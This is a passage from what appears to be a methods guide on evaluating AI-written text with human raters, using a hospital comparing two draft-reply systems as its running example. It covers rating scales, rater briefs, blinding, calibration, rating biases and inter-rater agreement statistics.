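Besides scoring texts, comparing pairs and marking errors, raters can pick the best and worst texts in a small set, which is called best-worst choice. Four texts form six pairs, and picking the best and worst shows which text is better in five of them.

Popp and colleagues compared six methods on answers by four models that were available in early 2024. Two of the methods were spoken and written comments. The other four produced rankings:

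| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Luminous | Mistral |
| Yes or no on each criterion | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Luminous | Mistral |
| Pairwise comparison | GPT-4 | Luminous | Llama 2 | Mistral |
| Best-worst choice | GPT-4 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Luminous |

The last row follows the scores Popp and colleagues report, although their discussion ranks Mistral last there too. GPT-4 ranked first under every method, but the order of the other models varied.

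Some of this movement may be due to the raters rather than the methods, because each method had a different group of five participants. The three lower models were also almost tied, with average scores of 2.89, 2.81 and 2.72 out of 5. GPT-4's lead was easier to detect because the researchers used one good and one bad answer from each model, and GPT-4's bad answer was perfectly usable while Luminous's consisted of the letters A to E. A difference this large is likely to survive a change of method, though a small one may not.

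Pairwise comparison was the slowest method, taking 61 minutes per person compared with 26 for scoring, and participants found it tedious. But each participant had to judge all 28 possible pairs of eight texts on ten criteria. The hospital has only two systems, so each question produces one pair.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers judged AI-written legal work much faster by comparing versions in pairs than by scoring them. The study used 51 lawyers and 30 tasks. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write intermediate, good and excellent versions, so that they could test both methods against the intended order. For each task, a lawyer either compared three versions in pairs or scored them with a rubric, a detailed list of points to award or deduct. A pairwise judgement took a median of 1.9 minutes and favoured the version intended to be better 66.9% of the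 time. A rubric score took a median of 4.7 minutes, and the scores put the intended better version ahead 54.2% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

Much of that advantage may be due to length, because the better versions were usually longer. Yang and colleagues wrote new, longer versions of the weaker texts and asked some of the lawyers to compare again. They estimate that about two-thirds of the pairwise method's 17-point lead over chance was associated with length. That would leave a lead of about 6 points, compared with 4 for the rubrics, though length may have contributed to the rubrics' lead too. Longer legal work can be better because it covers more exceptions, so preferring it isn't necessarily a bias. The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to the differences between versions. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, lists the rubrics as reused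 from an existing benchmark, and about three-quarters of comparisons on individual rubric points were ties.

Pairwise comparison doesn't show whether either system is safe, because a dangerous draft can still win or tie if the other is dangerous too. To assess correctness, clinicians should mark each error and rate how serious it is, so that the vendor also knows what to fix. Pairwise comparison is a good choice for assessing clarity, where the hospital mainly wants to know which system patients find easier to understand.

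A study can also combine preferences with separate ratings. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) had 35 attorney editors compare answers from Thomson Reuters' own system with those of competitors. The editors chose a favourite or declared no preference, then rated each answer separately for legal soundness, completeness and other qualities. On legal questions, they preferred the Thomson system to every competitor. Their ratings showed almost no difference in legal soundness, but the system led by 5 to 10 points out of 100 on completeness. A reader who saw only the preferences might have concluded that the system was more accurate about the law. Thomson Reuters was testing its own product, but the separate ratings make the result easier to interpret.

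### Choosing the points on a scale

A rating scale needs points that raters can tell apart, because adding more points doesn't make their opinions more precise. Elangovan and colleagues report that people repeat very high and very low ratings more consistently than middle ones, and cite a study in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again soon afterwards.

*GANDR* (2026), a study of AI-written legal answers, shows how one badly defined step on a rating scale can cause disagreement. Its two human raters almost always agreed with each other, but whenever the LLM judge gave an answer 4 out of 5, both of them gave it 5. They evidently differed from the judge on what separates a very good answer from a perfect one. The evaluator can merge two such points if the difference between them doesn't affect any decision; otherwise, the brief needs an example on each side of the boundary.

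The best scale also depends on its purpose. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that people and LLM judges agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5. That is useful for replacing human raters with an LLM judge, but it doesn't show that 0 to 5 gives the most accurate human ratings. A scale with too few points can also frustrate raters. Popp and colleagues had five people answer yes or no, and two of them wanted a way to say "partly".

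For correctness, the hospital could use the ratings "no error", "minor error", "error that could cause harm" and "can't judge". It could define the harmful category by what would happen to a patient who followed the advice. Without "can't judge", a clinician who doesn't know the answer would have to guess.

### One standard or each rater's own view

A brief can require all raters to apply the same standard or invite each to give a personal view. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues call the first kind prescriptive and the second descriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). They gave three groups of 20 people different briefs and asked them whether each of the same 200 Twitter posts was hateful.

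| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 74% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

The researchers chose posts that had divided earlier raters, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary posts. But all three groups saw the same posts, and the contrast between the groups is large. The short definition, which described hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, had no visible effect, evidently because people still used their own idea of what counts as abuse. An evaluator who adds a one-sentence definition may think the brief is prescriptive when raters are still giving personal opinions.

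A prescriptive brief is right for a question such as "How many drafts break our safety rules?" If raters disagree, either someone has misapplied the rules or the rules are unclear, and the hospital should find out which. A descriptive brief is right for "How many patients find this draft clear?" Disagreement may be part of the answer here, and giving patients a rule for which drafts are clear would keep them from reporting their own views.

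The hospital therefore needs both a single standard and patients' own views. Correctness and risk warning should be judged by the single standard, and clarity by each patient's own view. For relevance, patients can say whether a reply tells them what they would have wanted to know, while clinicians apply a written rule about when a more serious problem takes priority over the question asked.

### How a brief can manufacture agreement

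Detailed guidelines raised agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment because people applied the same rules, and they would have done so even if the rules had been bad. Suppose the hospital tells its clinicians to accept any risk warning that includes advice to contact the ward. System A ends every draft with "Contact the ward if you have any concerns." The clinicians accept all of A's drafts, but their perfect agreement shows only that A repeats a stock phrase. A patient with a possible blood clot still hasn't learned that her calf pain is a warning sign or that she should call today.

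A long list of rules can also narrow what raters look for. *Beyond Prompts* found that an LLM judge, GPT-5.2, seldom marked false errors when given detailed definitions of error types, but missed many real ones, including serious ones. Shorter instructions worked better. People may react differently, but a clinician with a 20-page catalogue could easily start checking for the listed errors and stop asking whether the advice is safe. Elangovan and colleagues warn that instructions that are hard to remember can lower agreement between raters instead of raising it.

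As a safeguard, raters can record which rule they applied to each text, an approach that *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) develops. If one rule produced 80% of the accepted warnings, the hospital can reread those drafts and check that the rule makes sense. Raters should also be able to report a problem that no rule covers.

Leading language can push raters toward the same answer even without any rules. "How much clearer is the new reply?" assumes that it is clearer. A neutral version is "Which reply is clearer, or are they equally clear?" *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) points out that giving one category a longer definition can make it seem more important. Examples can do the same. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) traced biases in sets of test questions written by crowd workers to the researchers' instructions. Rating is a different task, but if every example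 of an error in the hospital's brief concerns drug doses, clinicians may well pay less attention to missing warnings. The examples should cover several kinds of error and come from both systems.

### What raters may look up and what they should not know

Clinicians who check a fasting time from memory may rely on an outdated figure. The brief should include the current guidelines and a drug reference, and clinicians should name their source when they mark an error. If only some raters look things up, differences in effort will look like differences of opinion. Patients who judge clarity should not look anything up, since the hospital wants to know whether the reply makes sense on its own. Neither group should ask a chatbot for a verdict.

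Blinding means withholding information that could influence raters' judgements, above all which system wrote a text. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), experts who rated AI research reports did not know which system had written each one, and could not see the automatic scores or one another's ratings. Hiding scores and ratings is useful because a rater who sees that a program or a colleague has already approved a text may read it less critically.

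Removing the system's name may not hide which system wrote an answer. A sample report by an early version of the Thomson system contains a link to Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. If the answers in the blind comparison had similar links, the editors could have guessed which system wrote them. The hospital should remove signatures, product names and standard closing lines that identify a system, unless raters must judge them. Clinicians can check correctness in plain text, but patients should see the headings and bullet points that real replies would have, because these affect clarity.

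The hospital should also randomize, for each question, whether A's draft appears on the left or the right. If A's draft is always on the left, raters may recognise its style after a few questions and form an opinion of the system. The staff who talk to raters shouldn't know which system wrote which draft either, since they could give it away.

Raters need an honest explanation of the study, but they don't need to know what the researchers hope to find. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), annotators knew their work would appear in a research paper but not what the paper was about. The hospital can say that it is evaluating AI-written draft replies to patients, as long as it says the same about every draft. It should not say that one product is cheaper, newer or preferred by management.

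### Practice, calibration and independent rating

Raters often don't realize that they don't understand a brief until they try to use it. Popp and colleagues' participants worked with a supervisor nearby, and some needed to ask questions to finish. Many didn't know whether to compare an answer with the source text or with the question. Participants also seldom used the comment box unless reminded. The hospital should therefore hold at least the first practice session in person or by video.

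Calibration starts like the earlier pilot, but its purpose is to get the chosen panel to use the final brief in the same way:

1. Each clinician rates about ten practice drafts alone, including several borderline ones.
2. The panel meets to discuss the drafts on which verdicts differed. The chair shows the ratings without names and asks which words in the brief led to each verdict.
3. The hospital rewrites unclear passages and adds the borderline cases to the examples.
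4. Each clinician rates ten new drafts alone. If the panel still disagrees about what the brief means, the hospital repeats the process.
5. The hospital fixes the brief, and the clinicians rate the real drafts without discussing them. Practice drafts don't count towards the result.

The fourth step is necessary because people can agree about the first ten drafts by remembering what the panel decided. The hospital should also decide how much agreement it needs to go ahead before it sees any ratings, or it may be tempted to stop as soon as the figures look good. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), for example, set a minimum of 75% agreement between pairs of raters before data collection began.

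A panel that reaches agreement in a meeting may be relying on understandings that nobody wrote down. Chen and colleagues required that another professional in the same field, with no experience of the particular niche, be able to apply their scoring checklists correctly. The hospital can test its finished brief in a similar way by giving it to a clinician who missed the meeting. If her verdicts differ from the panel's and she can't find the reason in the brief, the brief leaves out something the panel agreed on.

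Patients need practice with the screen and the questions, but they shouldn't meet to agree on which drafts are clear. That would replace their separate opinions with a group opinion.

### A bad brief and a better one

Risk warning is the hospital's most difficult criterion, to judge by *CQA-Eval*. A hurried project manager might write this:

> Risk warning: How well does the draft communicate all potential risks? Rate it from 1 to 10. A good reply is thorough and professional. We have worked hard to make the new software safe and hope you will be impressed by its warnings.

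No reply can cover all potential risks, so each clinician will draw the line somewhere else. Nothing explains the difference between a 6 and a 7. "Thorough and professional" invites raters to reward length and a confident tone, and the last sentence tells them what result the hospital wants. A better brief would be longer but easier to use:

> To judge the draft's risk warnings, read the patient's question and the whole draft. Next to the question is a list of dangers that a reply to this patient should mention. Rate each danger "covered" if the draft describes the danger or its signs and tells the patient what to do and how soon. Rate it "partly covered" if the draft mentions the danger or its signs but the action or the timing is missing or wrong. Rate it "missing" if the draft doesn't mention the danger or its signs. General advice such as "contact us with any concerns" doesn't count.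 If you can't judge, choose "can't judge" and please say why. For example, suppose a patient asks which painkiller she can take for calf pain after surgery, and the only danger listed is a blood clot. "Calf pain can be a sign of a clot, so call the ward today" covers it. "Call us if the pain in your calf gets worse" partly covers it, because she should not wait. Ignore length, style and errors on other subjects, which you will judge separately. You may use the linked guidelines and drug reference, but please don't consult colleagues or a chatbot. If an important danger is not on the list, add it and name your source. AI wrote all the drafts, and we won't tell you which system wrote which.

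Two clinicians outside the panel should write the list from the patient's question alone. If they saw the drafts first, they might include whatever A mentioned and overlook what both systems left out. If a question involves no danger worth a warning, the list stays empty and the hospital does not score that question on this criterion.

A checklist of what an answer should contain lets raters check for omissions, and *CQA-Eval* suggests trying such checklists. Raters may still disagree on some items. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys judged individual checklist items and agreed with the majority verdict 83.4% of the time. With three raters giving yes-or-no verdicts, that figure can't fall below 67%, so the attorneys were unanimous on only about half of the items.

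The list is also a partial answer key. If its two writers forget a danger, most raters will probably overlook it too, and their agreement will make the mistake hard to notice. The panel may still catch the omission and add it in the space for additional dangers. At five minutes per question, writing the lists for 200 questions would take each writer about 17 hours.

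## Biases in the ratings: length, confident tone, expectations, order and shifting standards

Even with a good brief, the hospital's raters may respond to features of a draft that they weren't asked to judge. Patients may choose the longer of two replies because it looks more helpful, and clinicians may check a confident draft less closely than a hesitant one. The hospital has to measure these biases or design the study so that they affect A and B equally.

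### Length and formatting

People tend to choose longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of AI answers in seven languages and chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time. Twelve LLM judges chose it 64.9% of the time on average, so replacing people with LLM judges would not remove this bias.

Longer replies may deserve higher ratings if they say more, but raters can also use length as a shortcut because it is easier to judge than content. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive, which fits either explanation.

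Yang and colleagues tried to separate length from quality by lengthening the weaker legal texts in their study. In the original comparisons, the better text was the longer one 99.3% of the time. The researchers reversed each difference in length, so they replaced a weaker text that was 400 words shorter than the excellent one with a version about 400 words longer. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs and chose the excellent text 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

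Suppose that length helps the longer text equally in both rounds and that nothing else changed. Then

- before: 50 + quality + length = 70.3
- after: 50 + quality − length = 43.7

Solving the two equations gives 7.0 percentage points for quality and 13.3 for length. The quality figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.7 to 13.2), and the length figure may include real improvements in the rewritten texts. The original comparisons do suggest that the lawyers used length as a shortcut. They chose the better version 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. If they had given credit for each additional point a text made, they would probably have responded more strongly to the larger differences.

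The hospital can run a cleaner test by adding words without adding information. Its staff could pad 40 drafts with courtesies and repetition, and a clinician could confirm that the medical content is the same. If five patients compare each padded draft with its original and 60% of the 200 choices go to the padded one, extra content can't explain the preference. The test requires 200 extra comparisons and some editing. To check whether the extra length of A's drafts is useful, the hospital can count how many of the listed dangers and necessary facts each system's drafts cover. The extra length is useful only if A's drafts cover more than B's.

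Formatting can have a similar effect. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 contests on compar:IA, the French public arena. In conversations with a single question, each standard deviation of additional bold type was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 57%. In longer conversations the odds were only 7.4% higher. Visitors who ask more questions may pay less attention to formatting, but they may also differ from other visitors or have different aims. These are associations, so they don't establish that bold type caused the wins.

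An evaluator can estimate the influence of length and formatting from the votes themselves. LMSYS (2024), the organisation that then ran Chatbot Arena, added the differences in length and in the numbers of headings and lists to the regression behind its ranking. With length alone, the regression looks like this:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + w × (length of A − length of B)

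The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so 0 means a 50% win rate. If patients choose A 58% of the time, the log-odds are ln(0.58 / 0.42), or 0.32. Suppose the regression attributes 0.25 of this to the greater length of A's drafts. The remaining 0.07 corresponds to a win rate of about 52%, so A has almost no lead after adjusting for length.

Arena reports that its ranking changed after this adjustment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a second leaderboard that adjusts for each answer's length, formatting and loading time.

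The adjustment needs no extra ratings, but if longer drafts win because they answer the question more fully, the regression will treat that merit as an effect of length and remove it. It also can't separate A's quality from its length if A's drafts are always longer by the same amount. The hospital should report both the raw and adjusted figures.

### Confident wording

A fact stated without hesitation sounds as if someone has checked it. To test whether raters rely on this impression, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make five models from 2023 answer the same kinds of request in different tones. One instruction was to respond with caution and uncertainty, and another was to respond with authority. Paid participants, who could look things up online, then marked factual errors. The researchers checked 300 outputs themselves, about 60 for each instruction.

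| Instruction to the model | Outputs in which raters marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters missed about nine in ten errors in the assertive answers, and most of the errors in every other condition except the cautious one. With so few outputs per condition, the rise in the researchers' column could be due to chance. But the raters marked less than a third as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, which is too few even if both contained the same number.

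The experiment did not isolate the effect of tone, because the instructions also changed the content: cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also judged the raters against their own standard, and they knew what they were looking for.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a newer study in which people decided whether to accept an AI assistant's answers. When the researchers added hedges only to wrong answers, acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct answers barely changed. In another condition, a program added hedges wherever the assistant seemed unsure, including to some correct answers. People accepted 49% of these hedged correct answers, compared with 87% of correct answers without hedges, although the differences in this condition were not statistically significant.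 Relying on tone therefore helps raters only when confident answers are more likely to be correct than hedged ones.

Tone is a particular problem when an evaluator compares AI text with human text. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people who gave advice on quiz questions used hedging words about 40% more often than the language models did. If the hospital compared AI drafts with replies by its own nurses, raters might prefer the AI drafts only because the nurses admitted uncertainty.

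Other differences in tone may matter less. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one and found no significant difference in ratings of helpfulness (6.16 and 5.98), naturalness or overall preference.

Clinicians should rate the drafts in their original wording, not in versions edited to sound equally confident. Patients will read the original, and sounding surer than the evidence allows is an important error. The hospital can test how far confident wording misleads its clinicians. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) offers a method that keeps the content fixed by swapping only marker words, such as "might" and "definitely", and assigns the tone at random whether or not a text contains an error.

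For example, the hospital could write a hesitant and a confident version of 20 drafts with planted errors and show each of six clinicians one version of each draft. That gives 60 verdicts on each tone, enough to notice if clinicians find 80% of the hesitant errors but only 60% of the confident ones, though not enough to detect a difference of five percentage points. If clinicians miss more of the confident errors, the hospital should require them to look up every dose and time limit in a draft, including those that seem right. This will slow the rating, but patients are most likely to act on confident errors.

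### What raters believe about the source

Raters who expect a system to be good may rate it higher. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested this with 162 paid participants and six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Each participant first saw a page with a model's name and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw the page for the model they were about to use, a third saw the page for a stronger model from the same company, and the rest saw the page for a weaker one. They then used their model to produce an image, a job-related message and some funny acronyms.

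Before they started, participants who had seen the page of a stronger model than the one they would use rated their own model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who had seen the page of a weaker one rated theirs at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The first group gave higher ratings even though its models were weaker on average. Its models were weaker because the best model in a family could not be in the first group and the worst could not be in the second.

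Morabito and colleagues also had GPT-5 score the finished work. The scores depended on which model people had used, but what people had read about the model had no significant effect on them. Changes in people's opinion of the model were almost unrelated to these scores but closely related to whether people felt the model had met their expectations. The researchers conclude that user ratings measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model. Their evidence for that comparison is weak, because GPT-5's scores correlated at only about 0.30 with human raters' scores of the same work, and the human raters agreed with one another no better. Such a noisy measure of quality could easily hide a real link between quality and opinion. The effect of the description itself is much better established, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

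Experiments on labelling text as AI-written have had mixed results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews a series of 13 experiments in which disclosing AI use lowered trust, and an older experiment in which readers preferred news articles labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as computer-written. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labels made content seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

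*Know Your Author* (2026) found that authorship labels had no significant effect on judgements of short fiction. About 250 readers rated stories labelled as human (average 4.72), labelled as AI (4.52) or without a label (4.37). The difference between the two labels is 0.20, with a margin of roughly 0.4 either way if the groups were about equal in size. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the AI label lowers ratings moderately or raises them slightly.

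Withholding the source, as the hospital's brief does, prevents most of these effects, but raters will still guess. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people who saw unlabelled pictures tended to credit the ones they liked to human artists, whoever had made them. If the same is true of text, asking raters to guess the author after they have rated won't show whether the guess affected the rating, because a rater may have guessed "human" as a result of liking the text.

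Blinding can also make ratings less valid. If the hospital plans to tell patients that AI drafted their replies, blind ratings may overstate how well patients will receive them. A random half of the patients could rate the drafts with the notice that real patients will see. The hospital would learn how much the notice matters, but with only half as many ratings for each question.

In a live pilot, staff know which product they are using, so blinding is impossible. The hospital can at least introduce A and B with the same script and ask staff beforehand how good they expect each system to be. If those who expected more from A also rate it higher, the hospital can compare A and B among people with similar expectations. Asking takes a minute per person, though a single question will miss some of what people believe.

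### Order, first impressions and fatigue

When comparing two texts, some raters favour the one they read first. In the *PRIMEAPE* data, annotators who had a preference chose the answer labelled A over answer B 58% to 64% of the time on most criteria. They may have favoured the first answer, or stronger models may have appeared first more often.

If the order of the drafts is random, the hospital can check for position bias without collecting more ratings. Suppose patients choose system A 62% of the time when its draft is on the left and 48% when it is on the right. The average, 55%, is a fair estimate of A's appeal, and being on the left raises A's share 7 points above that. If A's draft had always been on the left, the hospital would have reported 62%.

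A stricter check is to show the same pair to the same judge in both orders. When Mikhailov and colleagues did this with their LLM judges, the judges both times picked whichever text came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. Varying the order between patients is easier, because people remember what they have read and the hospital would have to wait weeks before showing them a pair again.

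The order of the questions also affects the ratings. Hosking and colleagues asked one group only for an overall score and had another group check for a list of errors first. Overall scores in the second group followed the listed errors more closely, presumably because those errors were fresh in the raters' minds. The hospital should therefore ask patients which reply they prefer before asking about relevance and clarity.

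One strong impression of a text can also affect how a rater judges everything else about it, which psychologists call the halo effect. Hosking and colleagues came across it while testing whether their raters were paying attention. They included some answers that a model had written to a different question. These answers deserved low marks for relevance, but the mismatch did not affect their accuracy or consistency. The raters nevertheless marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory.

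Carelessness can't explain this, because the raters gave the misplaced answer the lower rating more than 97% of the time. Their instructions even said that correct information on the wrong subject should count as factual. Apparently they decided the answer was bad and then found the other faults that a bad answer might have.

The hospital can use its planted-error test to check for a halo effect. Changing one dose makes a draft incorrect but no less relevant, so clinicians' relevance ratings should stay the same. If they fall, clinicians can judge all the drafts on one criterion before starting the next. But at four minutes a reading, one pass through 400 drafts takes 27 hours, and three passes take up to 80. To limit each clinician to one pass, the hospital can assign each criterion to different clinicians, but it then needs enough qualified people for all three.

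Tired raters may read faster, miss errors or become irritable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that people who had already voted at least ten times on Chatbot Arena were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than people with fewer votes in the same month. This is weak evidence of fatigue, because the earlier votes could be spread over months and people who vote often may be choosier to begin with.

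To detect fatigue, the hospital should give each clinician the questions in a different random order, so that drafts at the end of a session are as good on average as those at the start. If clinicians find errors in 12% of the first 20 drafts and 6% of the last 20, they have probably begun to miss some. Shorter sessions would help but make the study longer. Clinicians should also rate both systems' drafts for a question in the same session. If they rated all of A's drafts first and B's afterwards, B would benefit from their tiredness.

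### Harsh and lenient raters

Some raters score everything lower than others do. This severity doesn't bias a comparison of two systems if every rater judges both equally often, but it can reverse the result if they don't. Suppose two patients score drafts from systems A and B for clarity from 1 to 5. Both think A's drafts are slightly clearer, but Ms Hall scores every draft a full point lower than Mr Ortiz would. If the software gives Ms Hall mostly A's drafts and Mr Ortiz mostly B's, B can get the higher average score.

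| Rater | A's average score | B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Hall | 3.2 (80 drafts) | 3.0 (20 drafts) |
| Mr Ortiz | 4.2 (20 drafts) | 4.0 (80 drafts) |
| Both, as assigned | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Both, if each had rated 50 drafts from each system | 3.7 | 3.5 |

B leads by 0.4 in the pooled scores, although both raters scored A 0.2 higher than B. Balanced assignment gives the right answer and takes little effort, since the hospital only has to show each patient both drafts for every question the patient sees.

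If the ratings are already in, a severity model can repair them:

score = quality of the system + leniency of the rater + random error

The model estimates how lenient each rater is by comparing different raters' scores for the same system. In the example, Mr Ortiz scores both A and B one point higher than Ms Hall does, so the model attributes that point to his leniency and finds A 0.2 ahead. If Ms Hall had rated only A and Mr Ortiz only B, the model could not distinguish a harsh rater from a poor system. The estimate is imprecise when the overlap between raters is small.

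The model treats a harsh rater as equally harsh to both systems. If Ms Hall dislikes bullet points and only A uses them, her low scores for A reflect her opinion of A, and the hospital should not correct them as severity. Pairwise comparison avoids the need to correct for severity, because even a harsh rater has to say which draft is better. But the hospital still needs separate verdicts on whether each draft is good enough, and such verdicts have also changed over time.

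### Standards that rise as AI improves

A person who has grown used to better AI may reject an answer that would have satisfied them a year earlier. Measuring this requires many judgements of systems that have stayed the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* used 1,260,967 blind votes from Chatbot Arena, cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. The share of voters who said that both answers were bad averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

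Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of the votes that favoured one answer, and this share showed no trend. The 95% interval allows for a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction over seven months, while the share of "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points during 2023, but there were few votes from those months, so the evidence that comparisons stay stable comes mainly from 2024.

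The difference makes sense if voters reject both answers when the better one falls below some threshold of quality. A higher threshold would then lead to more rejections, but voters don't need a threshold to choose the better of two answers.

But something other than the voters may have changed. To test each of the main possibilities, the researchers repeated the analysis on votes that it could not easily have affected.

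| What else might have changed | Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| People asked harder questions | Easy, single questions in English | 1.30 |
| Companies ran the same models differently | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Companies ran the same models differently | Models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
| The website changed | Votes between one change to the page and the next | 1.03 |
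| Choosier people joined | The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Choosier people joined | The same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |

The rise persists in every row, although it is smaller in several. A changing crowd is the least supported explanation, since individual voters also became harsher. The records identify voters by network address, so a "voter" may sometimes be a household or an office, but that is unlikely to produce a steady rise. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. Each month's newcomers were 1.25 points more likely than the previous month's to reject both answers in their first recorded vote.

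The most serious remaining doubt is that regular voters may have learned to ask harder questions, which older models get wrong. The records label each question's difficulty but don't include its text. The analysis of easy questions makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but harder questions could account for part of the rise.

The researchers also found that people did not become harsher just after encountering a strong model, which suggests that standards rise slowly, with experience. We can't tell from the votes whether people now demand more from an answer or notice more of its faults. The votes also don't include which other AI systems each person had used, so the link between rising standards and better AI is plausible but unproven.

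Ratings can hide progress when raters' standards rise. The models on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against those of May 2023, where 50% means equal strength. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of all contests in August 2024, up from 19.4% at the start.

### Correcting scores with unchanged replies

If standards rise for all systems together, an evaluator can measure the rise on some unchanged items and subtract it from the scores of others. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tested this on 18 models. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly changes using only contests between other models, then subtracted those changes from the model's results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. Afterwards, only three did, and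 one appeared to be getting better.

The hospital may need such a correction if it tests A in January and B in June. Suppose it mixes the same old questions, with fixed replies, in with the new drafts both times. Patients say whether each reply would be acceptable.

| Replies | Acceptable in January | Acceptable in June |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 70% | 62% |
| System A | 80% | not tested |
| System B | not tested | 76% |

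B is probably about 4 points better than A, even though A scored 80% in January and B scored 76% in June. Patients' acceptance rate for the fixed replies was 8 points lower in June than in January, so B would probably have scored about 84% in January. Fixed replies are a stricter reference than Arena's unchanged models, which had to answer new questions every month.

The correction adds uncertainty. With 200 ratings of the fixed set each time, the 8-point fall has a margin of error of about 9 points, so standards may not have changed. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take 2,000 ratings each time. Having the same patients rate A and B in the same weeks would take much less work.

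A fixed set is more useful once the hospital has bought a system and wants to track its quality over several years. New patients should rate the set each time, since people who recognise a reply may repeat their earlier verdict. The hospital should also report the uncorrected share, because if patients have come to expect plainer explanations than an unchanged system gives, its falling scores reflect a real problem.

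## Checking the raters when there is no answer key

Planted errors let the hospital test the clinicians on a few drafts for which it knows the right verdict. For the other drafts, it can only compare the clinicians' verdicts with one another or ask a clinician to judge the same draft twice. These comparisons can expose someone who clicks at random or understands a criterion differently from everyone else, but not a mistake that every rater makes. If the whole panel believes that two hours without food is long enough before an operation, its verdicts on fasting advice will be consistent but wrong.

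### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two physicians judge the same 100 drafts as acceptable or unacceptable. Both accept 90 and both reject two. They split over the other eight, with each physician accepting four that the other rejects. They agree on 92 drafts, but two people who nearly always say "acceptable" would often agree without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, the most common form of kappa, estimates this chance agreement from how often each rater gives each verdict. Each physician accepted 94 drafts, so

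- chance agreement = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887
- kappa = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

Now suppose the drafts are much worse. The physicians agree on accepting 46 and rejecting 46, and they again disagree on eight, with each physician accepting four of them. Agreement is still 92%, but each physician now accepts half the drafts, so chance agreement is only 0.5 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.84.

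Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the low figure is still a useful warning. In the first set, each physician rejected six drafts, only two of which (33%) the other also rejected. In the second set, that share was 92%. The first set therefore gives little evidence that the physicians can recognise a bad draft.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, kappa was 0.000 on some tasks despite high agreement. One of the two annotators had given every item the same verdict, which always makes kappa zero. That annotator may have been right every time, but someone who hadn't looked at the items could have given the same answers.

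Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) explains that alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as larger than one between 4 and 5. For the first set of drafts, alpha is 1 − 0.08 / 0.113, or 0.29, almost the same as kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of legal document search, notes that alpha also drops when most ratings fall into one category.

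### Three ideas of chance

Randolph's kappa, which *CQA-Eval* used, assumes that a guessing rater picks every category equally often. With two categories, chance agreement is always 0.5, so kappa is 0.84 for both sets of drafts.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, starts from the idea that raters guess only some of the time. If at least one of two raters guesses, they will agree about half the time. Gwet estimates how often guessing happens as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of "acceptable" verdicts. This equals 1 when verdicts split evenly and approaches 0 as they bunch together. The resulting coefficient is called AC1. In the first set of drafts,

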